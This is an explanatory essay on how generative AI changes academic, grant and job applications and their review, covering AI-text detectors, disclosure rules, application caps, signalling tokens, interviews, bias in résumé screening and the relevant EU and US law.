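Both rows cover the same papers. With the longer passages, the detector gave all ten ChatGPT-written test papers a score of 100%. With the shorter ones, only seven reached 90%. The chairs chose the shorter passages, which let more rule-breakers through but made a high score stronger evidence.

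The detector was unlikely to flag authors who used no AI. Of 159 papers from another conference in 2022, before ChatGPT, none scored 50% or more even with long passages, and audits found that Pangram's false alarm rate was below 0.1%. The evidence is thinner for authors who used AI within the rules. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit passages from ten of the 2022 papers in various ways, and the detector flagged none of the permitted edits. But a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of such passages would still make no mistakes on ten of them about one time in eighteen. Authors who edit with a model also tend to do so throughout, so a detector that wrongly flagged one passage would probably flag the next as well.

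The chairs used other evidence as well as the scores. They rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%. They rejected another 79 that scored at least 80% and had other evidence against them, such as an author who had another paper rejected or had written several papers alone. The last 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had either denied using AI or not said whether they used it. The 123 papers given a chance to appeal scored between 80% and 90% and had no other evidence against them.

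An author's other papers are reasonable evidence, by the same logic as the base-rate table. But a co-author who had no part in those papers also lost this paper, usually without an appeal.

The chairs' main reason for the policy was that AI text shifts work from authors to reviewers. Even if an author has checked every line, readers can't tell, so they have to check the paper themselves or trust her declaration. The chairs also thought the field gained little in return from having AI write argumentative papers.

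One critic called the detector uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's own chairs. The critic reported scores from 24% to 69% but accepted that they didn't prove AI had written the papers. All the scores were below the 80% threshold. Assuming the critic used the chairs' settings, a paper scoring 69% would still have been rejected if its authors had said they used no AI.

To appeal, authors had to provide an online version history with drafts from before and after they used AI, and an analysis showing that the AI edits added no new substance. This is easy for authors whose editing software saves old versions, but those who kept no drafts can't provide this evidence even if they followed the rules. The success rate of these appeals would help show how far to trust a score of 85%, but the chairs published their account before the 15 June deadline.

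### What it costs to admit using AI

A rule that people must declare their use of AI is easy to run and doesn't require accusing anyone. Whether people obey it depends on how much they lose by answering honestly. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance, and declaring AI use would lower this to 25% because reviewers become suspicious. An author who hides it keeps the 30% chance unless someone finds out and rejects the paper. Hiding it therefore gives the author a better chance of acceptance if the risk of discovery is below one in six, since 30% × 5/6 = 25%.

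Some journals seem almost never to enforce their disclosure rules. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, describes three requests in two months to review papers that appeared to be largely or substantially AI-generated. The journals all required authors to disclose AI use, but each paper's disclosure was missing or incomplete. The editors said they would not act on this, though Munger could mention it in a critical review. Munger identified the AI text by reading it, and readers can be wrong. Recruiters asked to guess which Dutch cover letters ChatGPT had helped with did no better than chance. But if editors ignore even a well-founded complaint, the disclosure requirement penalises only authors who answer truthfully.

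A conference can encourage honesty by punishing concealed AI use more than declared use, as NeurIPS did. A position paper scoring between 50% and 80% could go on to review if its authors had declared their AI use, but not if they had denied it. The other way to encourage honesty is to make disclosure harmless. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which reviewers can describe how they used AI, such as asking a model to help check a proof, without stigma. Similarly, the British government advises that buyers may ask bidders about AI but shouldn't score the answer.

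### Two rules for reviewers at ICML

ICML 2026 tried to accommodate disagreement over AI by offering a choice between the two reviewing rules in its experiment. One banned reviewers from using AI, and the other allowed them to use it for limited help. Authors could insist on the ban only if they were willing to review under it too.

According to *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025), the organisers surveyed past reviewers before setting the policy. About 40% strongly preferred a ban on AI use and about 30% permission. Only 74 people answered, but a single rule would clearly have annoyed many of the volunteers the conference depends on. Nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban.

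*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI but used it anyway. The conference removed these reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author reviewing on each paper's behalf had broken the ban. ICML used its own check, rather than a text detector, that could show whether a reviewer had given the paper to a model, and a person examined every review it flagged.

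This check was much safer for honest reviewers than judging their style. Kim and colleagues report that the organisers designed it to have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one false alarm in some 53,000 reviews. The violations still affected other people, because co-authors lost papers over a review they hadn't written and area chairs had to find replacement reviewers.

The check was also easy to avoid, as its designers acknowledged, and it mostly caught people who copied a model's output carelessly. The 506 reviewers it caught were about 4.5% of those under the ban. In the later survey, 22.5% admitted violations, a figure that leaves out people already caught. If that figure is typical, ICML caught roughly one rule-breaker in six.

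The expected punishment for reviewers who cheated was small. ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions, so most of the papers rejected as punishment would probably have failed anyway. With a one-in-six chance of losing a paper, a reviewer who cheated had only about a 4.5% chance of losing an acceptance. This ignores embarrassment, which may matter more. As for the benefit, 76% of reviewers who used AI said it saved them time.

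Matching people by preference did give authors some of what they wanted. The table shows how many reviews Pangram's detector classed as human-written in a sample:

| Reviewer's preference | Rule the reviewer got | Human-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59% |
| Either | Ban | 47% |
| Either | AI allowed | 37% |
| AI allowed | AI allowed | 29% |

Reviewers who volunteered for the ban kept to it best, which is a reason to let reviewers choose. But an author who insisted on the ban could still expect about half of her reviews to show signs of AI. Scores were also nearly identical under the two rules in the randomised comparison, so respecting authors' wishes is a better reason for matching than improving decisions.

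ICML matched people by their views on AI in reviewing, regardless of whether AI had helped write the paper. Matching AI-assisted papers with AI-assisted reviewers would be riskier. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviewers gave somewhat higher scores to all papers, so with such matching authors could have gained by claiming to use AI. ICML planned to compensate if reviewers under the two rules scored differently.

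Even among reviewers who were allowed to use AI for some tasks, 36.5% admitted using it for a forbidden one, such as getting ideas for criticisms. Many reviewers who admitted inappropriate or borderline use blamed their workload or weren't sure which uses were allowed. Assigning each reviewer fewer papers or providing an approved model would reduce the temptation without accusing anyone. The conference could also record what reviewers asked the approved model, though they could still use another one.

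### Making applications scarce again

A receiver can replace the effort that AI saves applicants with another burden, such as a fee, instead of trying to find out who used AI. In the cover-letter example, AI made applying worthwhile for anyone with more than a 1% chance of getting a job worth 100. A fee of 20 would raise that threshold to 21%, and anyone who knew her chance was lower would not apply. The employer could then learn something about applicants' chances from the fact that they applied, even if a model had written every application.

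That depends on applicants roughly knowing their chances and on the fee being a similar burden for all of them. Twenty dollars is a bigger sacrifice for someone out of work, so a fee partly selects people who have money. Refunding the fee for all serious applications would help, but then someone has to read the applications to decide which are serious.

A cap gives people a reason to save their applications for their best chances, without charging them money. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) explains that some researchers had been submitting far more applications than usual, possibly with AI, and straining the review process. A few had submitted more than 40 in a single round, according to CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance.

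The same policy excludes applications that AI has "substantially developed", a phrase that the official notice doesn't define. If NIH detects AI after awarding a grant, it may start a misconduct inquiry, withhold future awards or end the grant, according to NIH (2025). The cap is far easier to enforce because NIH only has to count applications.

However, the cap has not stopped the growth in applications. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with some deadlines still to come. To cope, most review panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications instead of about half. The numbers might have been higher without the cap, and they don't show how much of the increase is due to AI.

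NIH's limit of six applications could never have reduced the total much, because only 1.3% of applicants exceeded it in 2024. If those people sent ten applications each and everyone else sent 1.5 on average, cutting the ten to six would remove about 3% of all applications. Someone who used to send one can now send three and stay well under the limit, and another application still takes her almost no effort. The cap protects reviewers from a few extreme cases, which was its stated purpose. To make ordinary applicants choose which ideas to submit, it would have to be closer to one or two, but that would also stop people with several good ideas from submitting them all.

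ICML used a subtler limit against authors who divide one piece of work into many papers. It treated all of an author's submissions as prior work for one another, so related papers had to cite and discuss each other. Under this rule, each additional paper on a theme makes the others look less original, but an author with two unrelated ideas is unaffected.

Limits of this kind can help with crowding, whatever its cause. Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) reports that the European Research Council received 7,710 applications for 373 grants to early-career researchers, 60% more applications than a year before. AI may have contributed, but the council had also extended eligibility from seven years after the doctorate to ten. UKRI (2026), Britain's main public research funder, is changing how it assesses applications partly in response to generative AI.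 Salmon (2026) points out in *the challenges of grant assessment reform* that tighter budgets have also increased competition there. Detectors would not reduce applications from people who write their own proposals but apply because there is less money elsewhere.

### A few tokens of interest

A less strict version of the cap lets people apply wherever they like but gives them only a few signals to show which places interest them most. The American Economic Association has run such a scheme for new economists since 2006, giving each job seeker two signals. It began because employers already had more applications than they could consider and couldn't tell who was likely to accept an offer.

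Suppose an employer gets 200 applications, 20 of them from people who particularly want the job. Half of those 20 send a token, as do 1% of the other 180. The employer gets about 12 tokens, and 85% of them come from people who are keen (10 / 11.8). Without the tokens, the employer would have to assume that each applicant had a 10% chance of being keen. Applicants can use a model to write as many enthusiastic letters as they want, but they still have only two tokens each.

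Using a token is as much of a sacrifice for a rich applicant as for a poor one, which isn't true of paying a fee, and applicants don't have to prove how they wrote their letters. The main risk is to applicants who use their tokens badly. An employer may also start to ignore everyone who didn't send one, including someone for whom the job was a close third choice. Tokens are a direct sign of interest, but they indicate ability only to the extent that applicants avoid wasting them on jobs they can't get.

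### Asking people to show what they know

An evaluator can learn about an applicant's ability by watching the applicant do something. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report on AI-written papers by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a small trial at the machine learning journal TMLR. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, one of the journal's editors-in-chief, took ten papers that it was about to reject without review and asked their authors for a conversation. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. Shah spoke to the other seven.

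Some questions were basic, such as what problem the paper addressed or what a symbol meant. Three papers' authors couldn't answer them. The journal eventually rejected all ten papers.

Shah chose the papers informally from those already due for rejection, so the trial can't show how common such authors are. A bad answer also doesn't prove that AI wrote the paper, since people can also forget, panic or rely too much on a co-author. But the method meets Spence's requirement for a signal, because an author who did the work can answer without preparing, while one who didn't has to study her own paper. Unlike a detector, it also doesn't penalise someone who wrote with AI and understands the result.

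A fifteen-minute call about each of ICML's 24,661 submissions would take about 6,200 hours in total, or three and a half hours for each of its 1,728 area chairs, which is a lot to ask of volunteers. Calling authors about a random 5% of submissions would take about 310 hours, but a one-in-twenty chance of a call is too low to deter authors if all they can lose is the paper. A larger penalty would be needed, perhaps a ban on submitting for several years, which some people in the ICML survey proposed for careless reviewers.

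Some researchers would rather judge applicants by their past work. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* reports a proposal that funders give less weight to the written application and more to the researcher, the team and their earlier projects, with AI helping to compare records. A record is much harder to fake than a proposal, but it is weak evidence of whether the new idea is good, and newcomers have hardly any record to judge. Funders who counted publications would also give researchers another reason to produce papers with AI, which would add to the conferences' problem.

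Work samples, in which applicants do a small piece of the job, rely less on an applicant's past. At home, an applicant may have a model do the work for her, as with a letter. Supervision prevents this, but banning AI would be a mistake where the job involves using it. A translator who will work with a model every day should take the test with one, because the employer needs to know how good the final translation will be.

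Tests also restore the effort that applying used to take, which is apparently why they worked so well in Danish university admissions. That effort can deter good applicants who have children or a second job, and most of it is wasted. If all 200 applicants for one job took a two-hour test, they would spend 400 hours on it, and 199 of them would not get the job. If the employer first used tokens to narrow the field to 12, the tests would take only 24 hours, but she would never test the good applicants who had used their tokens elsewhere.

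## What happens to people who are left out

Fees and tests can keep out good applicants who lack money or spare time. Language models on both sides also put other people at a disadvantage, including some who have never used one.

### People who write for themselves

Surveys that compare AI use by age, sex and income mostly measure general use, not use in job applications. The table shows the share of each group that often uses generative AI in private life, according to *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026).

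| Age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 24% | 33% |
| 25–34 | 26% | 38% |
| 35–44 | 16% | 29% |
| 45–54 | 13% | 20% |
| 55–64 | 7% | 12% |
| 65–74 | 6% | 8% |

Surveys in other countries found similar gaps. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 63.5% of Korean workers had tried generative AI, and that use was highest among people in their twenties and thirties, graduates, and high earners. In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women's odds of using it were 60% lower than men's. If half of men used it, about 29% of otherwise similar women would.

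These figures suggest that people who write their own applications are more often older, female and less well off. But applicants may differ from the general public, because people have more reason to use a tool when they expect it to help them. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, international applicants submitted AI-written essays far more often than Americans did. Lee and colleagues estimated slightly more AI text in essays by poorer applicants than in those by richer ones. So in university admissions, at least, applicants who write unaided may well be more fluent in English and better off than those who use AI. The pattern by age and sex could carry over to job applications, but these surveys can't confirm it.

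The measured harm to people who write unaided is small. On Freelancer.com, the reward for tailoring fell by 36% for letters written without the site's tool. For a letter one standard deviation more tailored than average, that would cut the advantage in callbacks from about 0.49 percentage points to 0.31, or about one fewer callback per 570 letters. Some of the letters written without the site's tool were probably written with ChatGPT, so the figure for people who used no AI could be different.

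The large estimates of the disadvantage to people who write without AI come from simulations, such as the 23% to 60% gap in shortlisting that Xu and colleagues calculated for evaluation by a model. Human readers have treated these applicants better. Dutch recruiters were not clearly more likely to want to interview students who had used ChatGPT, and the American master's programme admitted AI users slightly less often than similar applicants. When people do the reading, someone who writes her own letter mainly loses the credit she used to get for the effort. A model that favours AI text could harm her more, but how much this affects real applicants is still unknown.

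### Newcomers

When employers on Freelancer.com stopped trusting letters as much, they gave more weight to reputation, which newcomers don't have.

Suppose half of all freelancers are able. Able freelancers earn five stars on 90% of their jobs and weak ones on 60%, and able freelancers are three times as likely to send a well-tailored letter. By Bayes' rule, an employer should estimate the chance that a worker is able as follows:

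| | Letters carry no information | Worker sends a well-tailored letter |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 50% | 75% |
| Worker with five five-star jobs and no others | 88% | 96% |

A good letter raises the newcomer's chance of being hired by 25 percentage points and the established worker's by about 7. If letters stop being informative, the newcomer falls much further behind. She also can't easily catch up, because she needs a job to get her first review and employers now want reviews before they hire her.

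A worker who can't pay the site's low membership fee loses both the letter-writing tool and most of her chances to apply. Free members can send six bids a month, members who pay $4.99 can send 50, and members who pay $8.95 can send 100 and use the tool. In the two fields that Cui and colleagues studied, the average worker won roughly one job for every 190 bids. At that rate, a free member who used every bid would wait more than two and a half years for her first job, while a member on the $8.95 plan would wait about two months. Newcomers probably win less often than average, so the real waits may be longer.

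Cui and colleagues suggest that employers' shift to relying on reputation favours established workers, but they did not measure what happened to newcomers. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, newcomers lost some jobs when cover letters disappeared. On Upwork, though, workers with strong profiles lost part of their advantage, which could help newcomers.

Newcomers may also face bias when a model reads their résumés. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes a simulation in which models ranked résumés from people with different names. Biased outcomes rose by 22.2% when the researchers cut the résumés down to a name and a job title. The name had more influence when there was less information about the person's work. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, report that some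 systems discriminated substantially by race and gender in such a simulation, especially against Black men.

School leavers and people returning to work after caring for a relative or leaving prison have short résumés. But even a short résumé normally contains more than a name and a job title, so the 22.2% figure probably overstates the effect for most of them.

### People taken for machines

In a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland, Germany and Australia, 90% said they believe they have turned away real candidates because an application looked fake or AI-generated, and 34% said they often do (Human Resources Director, *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge*, 2026). *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, November 2026) words the finding less carefully, reporting that 90% of recruiters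 "admit" to turning away real candidates they thought were AI. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives 89% for the 500 respondents in Britain and Ireland. All three articles report the same survey, so they do not independently confirm one another.

Neither Kitson nor Human Resources Director gives the exact wording of the question, which matters because "fake or AI-generated" covers very different cases. It could include invented applicants, real people who polished their letters with ChatGPT, and real people who write in a formal style. Recruiters also seldom learn the truth about people they reject, so many of their answers must be guesses.

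The 90% doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, either. If a recruiter wrongly dismissed one real applicant in every 1,000, she would have a 90% chance of having done it at least once after 2,300 applications. At Greenhouse's American average of 194 applications per hire, that is about twelve hires. It is more worrying that 34% say they do it often, though "often" is vague.

Greenhouse sells hiring software and AI voice interviews, and its chief executive used the survey to argue that employers should offer every applicant an AI interview. The answers may still be accurate, but Greenhouse benefits if employers think they can't trust written applications. A less dramatic finding in Axios (2026) also suggests that employers have doubts. Only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems weren't weeding out qualified candidates.

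Recruiters failed to spot ChatGPT's help in the Dutch letters, so a recruiter who rejects applicants on suspicion of using it may do little better than chance.

*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports three online experiments on whom people suspect of using AI and how they treat those they suspect. Participants read press releases supposedly written by freelance marketers, whose invented profiles had names and photographs suggesting a particular gender, race or nationality. Participants said whether they thought each freelancer had used AI, rated the writing, and said how likely they would be to hire the person.

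Participants gave lower ratings to freelancers they suspected of using AI and were less likely to hire them, whatever group the freelancers seemed to belong to. Kadoma and colleagues found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and people who appeared foreign more than people who appeared to be white Americans. The researchers had expected the second result because readers might assume that non-native speakers need more help. They found no evidence that either group got lower ratings or was less likely to be hired.

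The experiments don't prove that suspicion lowers ratings, because participants formed their own suspicions and may have disliked a press release first and then blamed AI for it. Either way, an honest writer whose prose strikes a reader as bland has no simple way to prove that she didn't use AI.

*Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. This takes time and gives employers no information about their ability. It may not work for long, since AI users can ask a model for a less polished style.

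Employers most often respond by adding another interview with a person, as 57% of recruiters in the Greenhouse survey had done. An interview should help an applicant who has been wrongly suspected, but only if she reaches that stage. According to Greenhouse, about three applications in 100 lead to an interview.

### Recruiters who follow the model's advice

Kyra Wilson, a researcher at the University of Washington, cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject anyone without human review (University of Washington, 2025). This review protects applicants only if the reviewer corrects the model rather than just agreeing with it.

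Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. Participants read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good qualifications, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had no advice in the first round, and in the next three they saw recommendations that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written these recommendations themselves to control the bias, and based the moderate level of bias on how three real models ranked similar résumés.

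Because participants had to choose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick more people from one group than the other. The table shows how often they favoured white candidates for high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
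| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly, and resisted severe bias only a little. Some chose differently after seeing the recommendations even though they called them poor or unimportant.

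The study's participants were members of the public, not recruiters as in TechRepublic's headline. The headline's figure of 90% for how often they followed biased advice applies only to severe bias in high-status jobs.

A bigger limitation is that the four main candidates were equally qualified, and the AI never recommended the unqualified candidate. Participants who couldn't separate the four could use the recommendation as a tie-breaker without risking a worse choice. The experiment therefore shows that people follow a model's recommendation in close decisions, but it doesn't show whether they would follow one for someone clearly worse. Close decisions are common in hiring, though, and a bias that decides all of them can exclude many people.

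Participants also had trouble paying attention. They chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of 2,300 rounds (15%), and Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds from the analysis. Professional recruiters may concentrate better, but they read far more résumés in a day.

The university's announcement suggests implicit association tests as one remedy. These tests measure how quickly someone links, for example, white faces with high status. Bias fell by 13% when participants took one first, but none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so it is weak support for adding such tests to recruiters' training.

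The experiment concerned race and did not test a preference for AI-written text, but its result suggests that a recruiter who follows a model's ranking could pass on that preference too. The recruiter would probably find it harder to notice than a list containing only white candidates.

Better software can make people less careful. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) summarises a study of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced ones. One plausible reason is that they stopped checking advice that was usually right. This is evidence of lost attention, which could return as soon as they stop using the software. To show that recruiters lose skill, researchers would have to test them without AI before and after a long period of using it.

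Overruling the software does not always lead to better hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* cites research on 15 service-sector companies that screened applicants with a test. Managers who seemed to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. The review argues that human oversight does little unless people have the time, authority and information to correct the system.

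Which applicants a human reviewer sees also matters. If a model passes ten of 100 applications to a recruiter, she can correct its mistakes about those ten. The other 90 applicants get no human review, even though a person makes the final choice.

### What the law offers them

Applicants can't ask for a review if they don't know a model judged them. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey of 2,950 job seekers, 70% said nobody had clearly told them beforehand that AI would evaluate them, and 46% wanted the option of a human interviewer. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that candidates will accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules.

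In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, a law allows it, or the applicant explicitly agrees. When the employer relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her own view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

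The contract exception may apply to more employers as applications multiply. European data protection authorities accepted in 2018 guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need software to make a first selection. Applicants who use AI to apply for many more jobs therefore strengthen employers' case for rejecting people automatically.

Article 22 doesn't apply when a person really makes the decision. The guidance requires that person to have the authority and competence to change the outcome, so a recruiter who approves every score would not be enough. In a 2023 case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to hiring, more rejections could fall under Article 22 when recruiters defer to a model. Britain's Data (Use and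 Access) Act 2025, by contrast, gives employers more freedom to automate such decisions but keeps the right to human intervention.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, including software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates or decides university admissions. It does not class peer review or public tenders as high-risk uses. Employers must tell applicants that they use such a system and assign competent people to oversee it, and applicants can ask for an explanation of its role in a decision. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. People rejected in late 2026 can rely on them only if that delay did not become law.

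American rules vary by place and focus on discrimination:

- New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, covering sex, race and ethnicity, and notice to candidates.
- Illinois has required employers since January 2026 to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. It also prohibits uses that discriminate against legally protected groups.
- California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools.
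- Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included a chance to appeal to a person, but lawmakers postponed it the following year.

In the best-known lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged in 2023 that the software company's screening tools had discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied to employers that used them. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated. If the agent theory succeeds, applicants could hold a vendor responsible as well as the employer.

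None of these laws treats writing without AI as a protected characteristic. An applicant rejected for a job because a model scored ChatGPT's style higher could ask for human review under Article 22, where it applies, but the reviewer wouldn't have to ignore the style. Under discrimination law, the applicant would usually have to show that the scoring harmed a protected group, such as women or older people, because its members use AI less.

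That could be hard to show even if the model were heavily biased. Suppose it shortlists 10% of people who write unaided and 16% of equally good people who use AI. Suppose also that applicants aged 25 to 34 use AI for their applications at the rates in the table above, 26% of women and 38% of men. The model would then shortlist about 11.6% of the women and 12.3% of the men. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80% as a sign of discrimination, and here the women's rate is 94% of the men's. An audit by sex would therefore find little wrong, even though applicants who wrote unaided were more than a third less likely to be shortlisted than equally good applicants who used AI.
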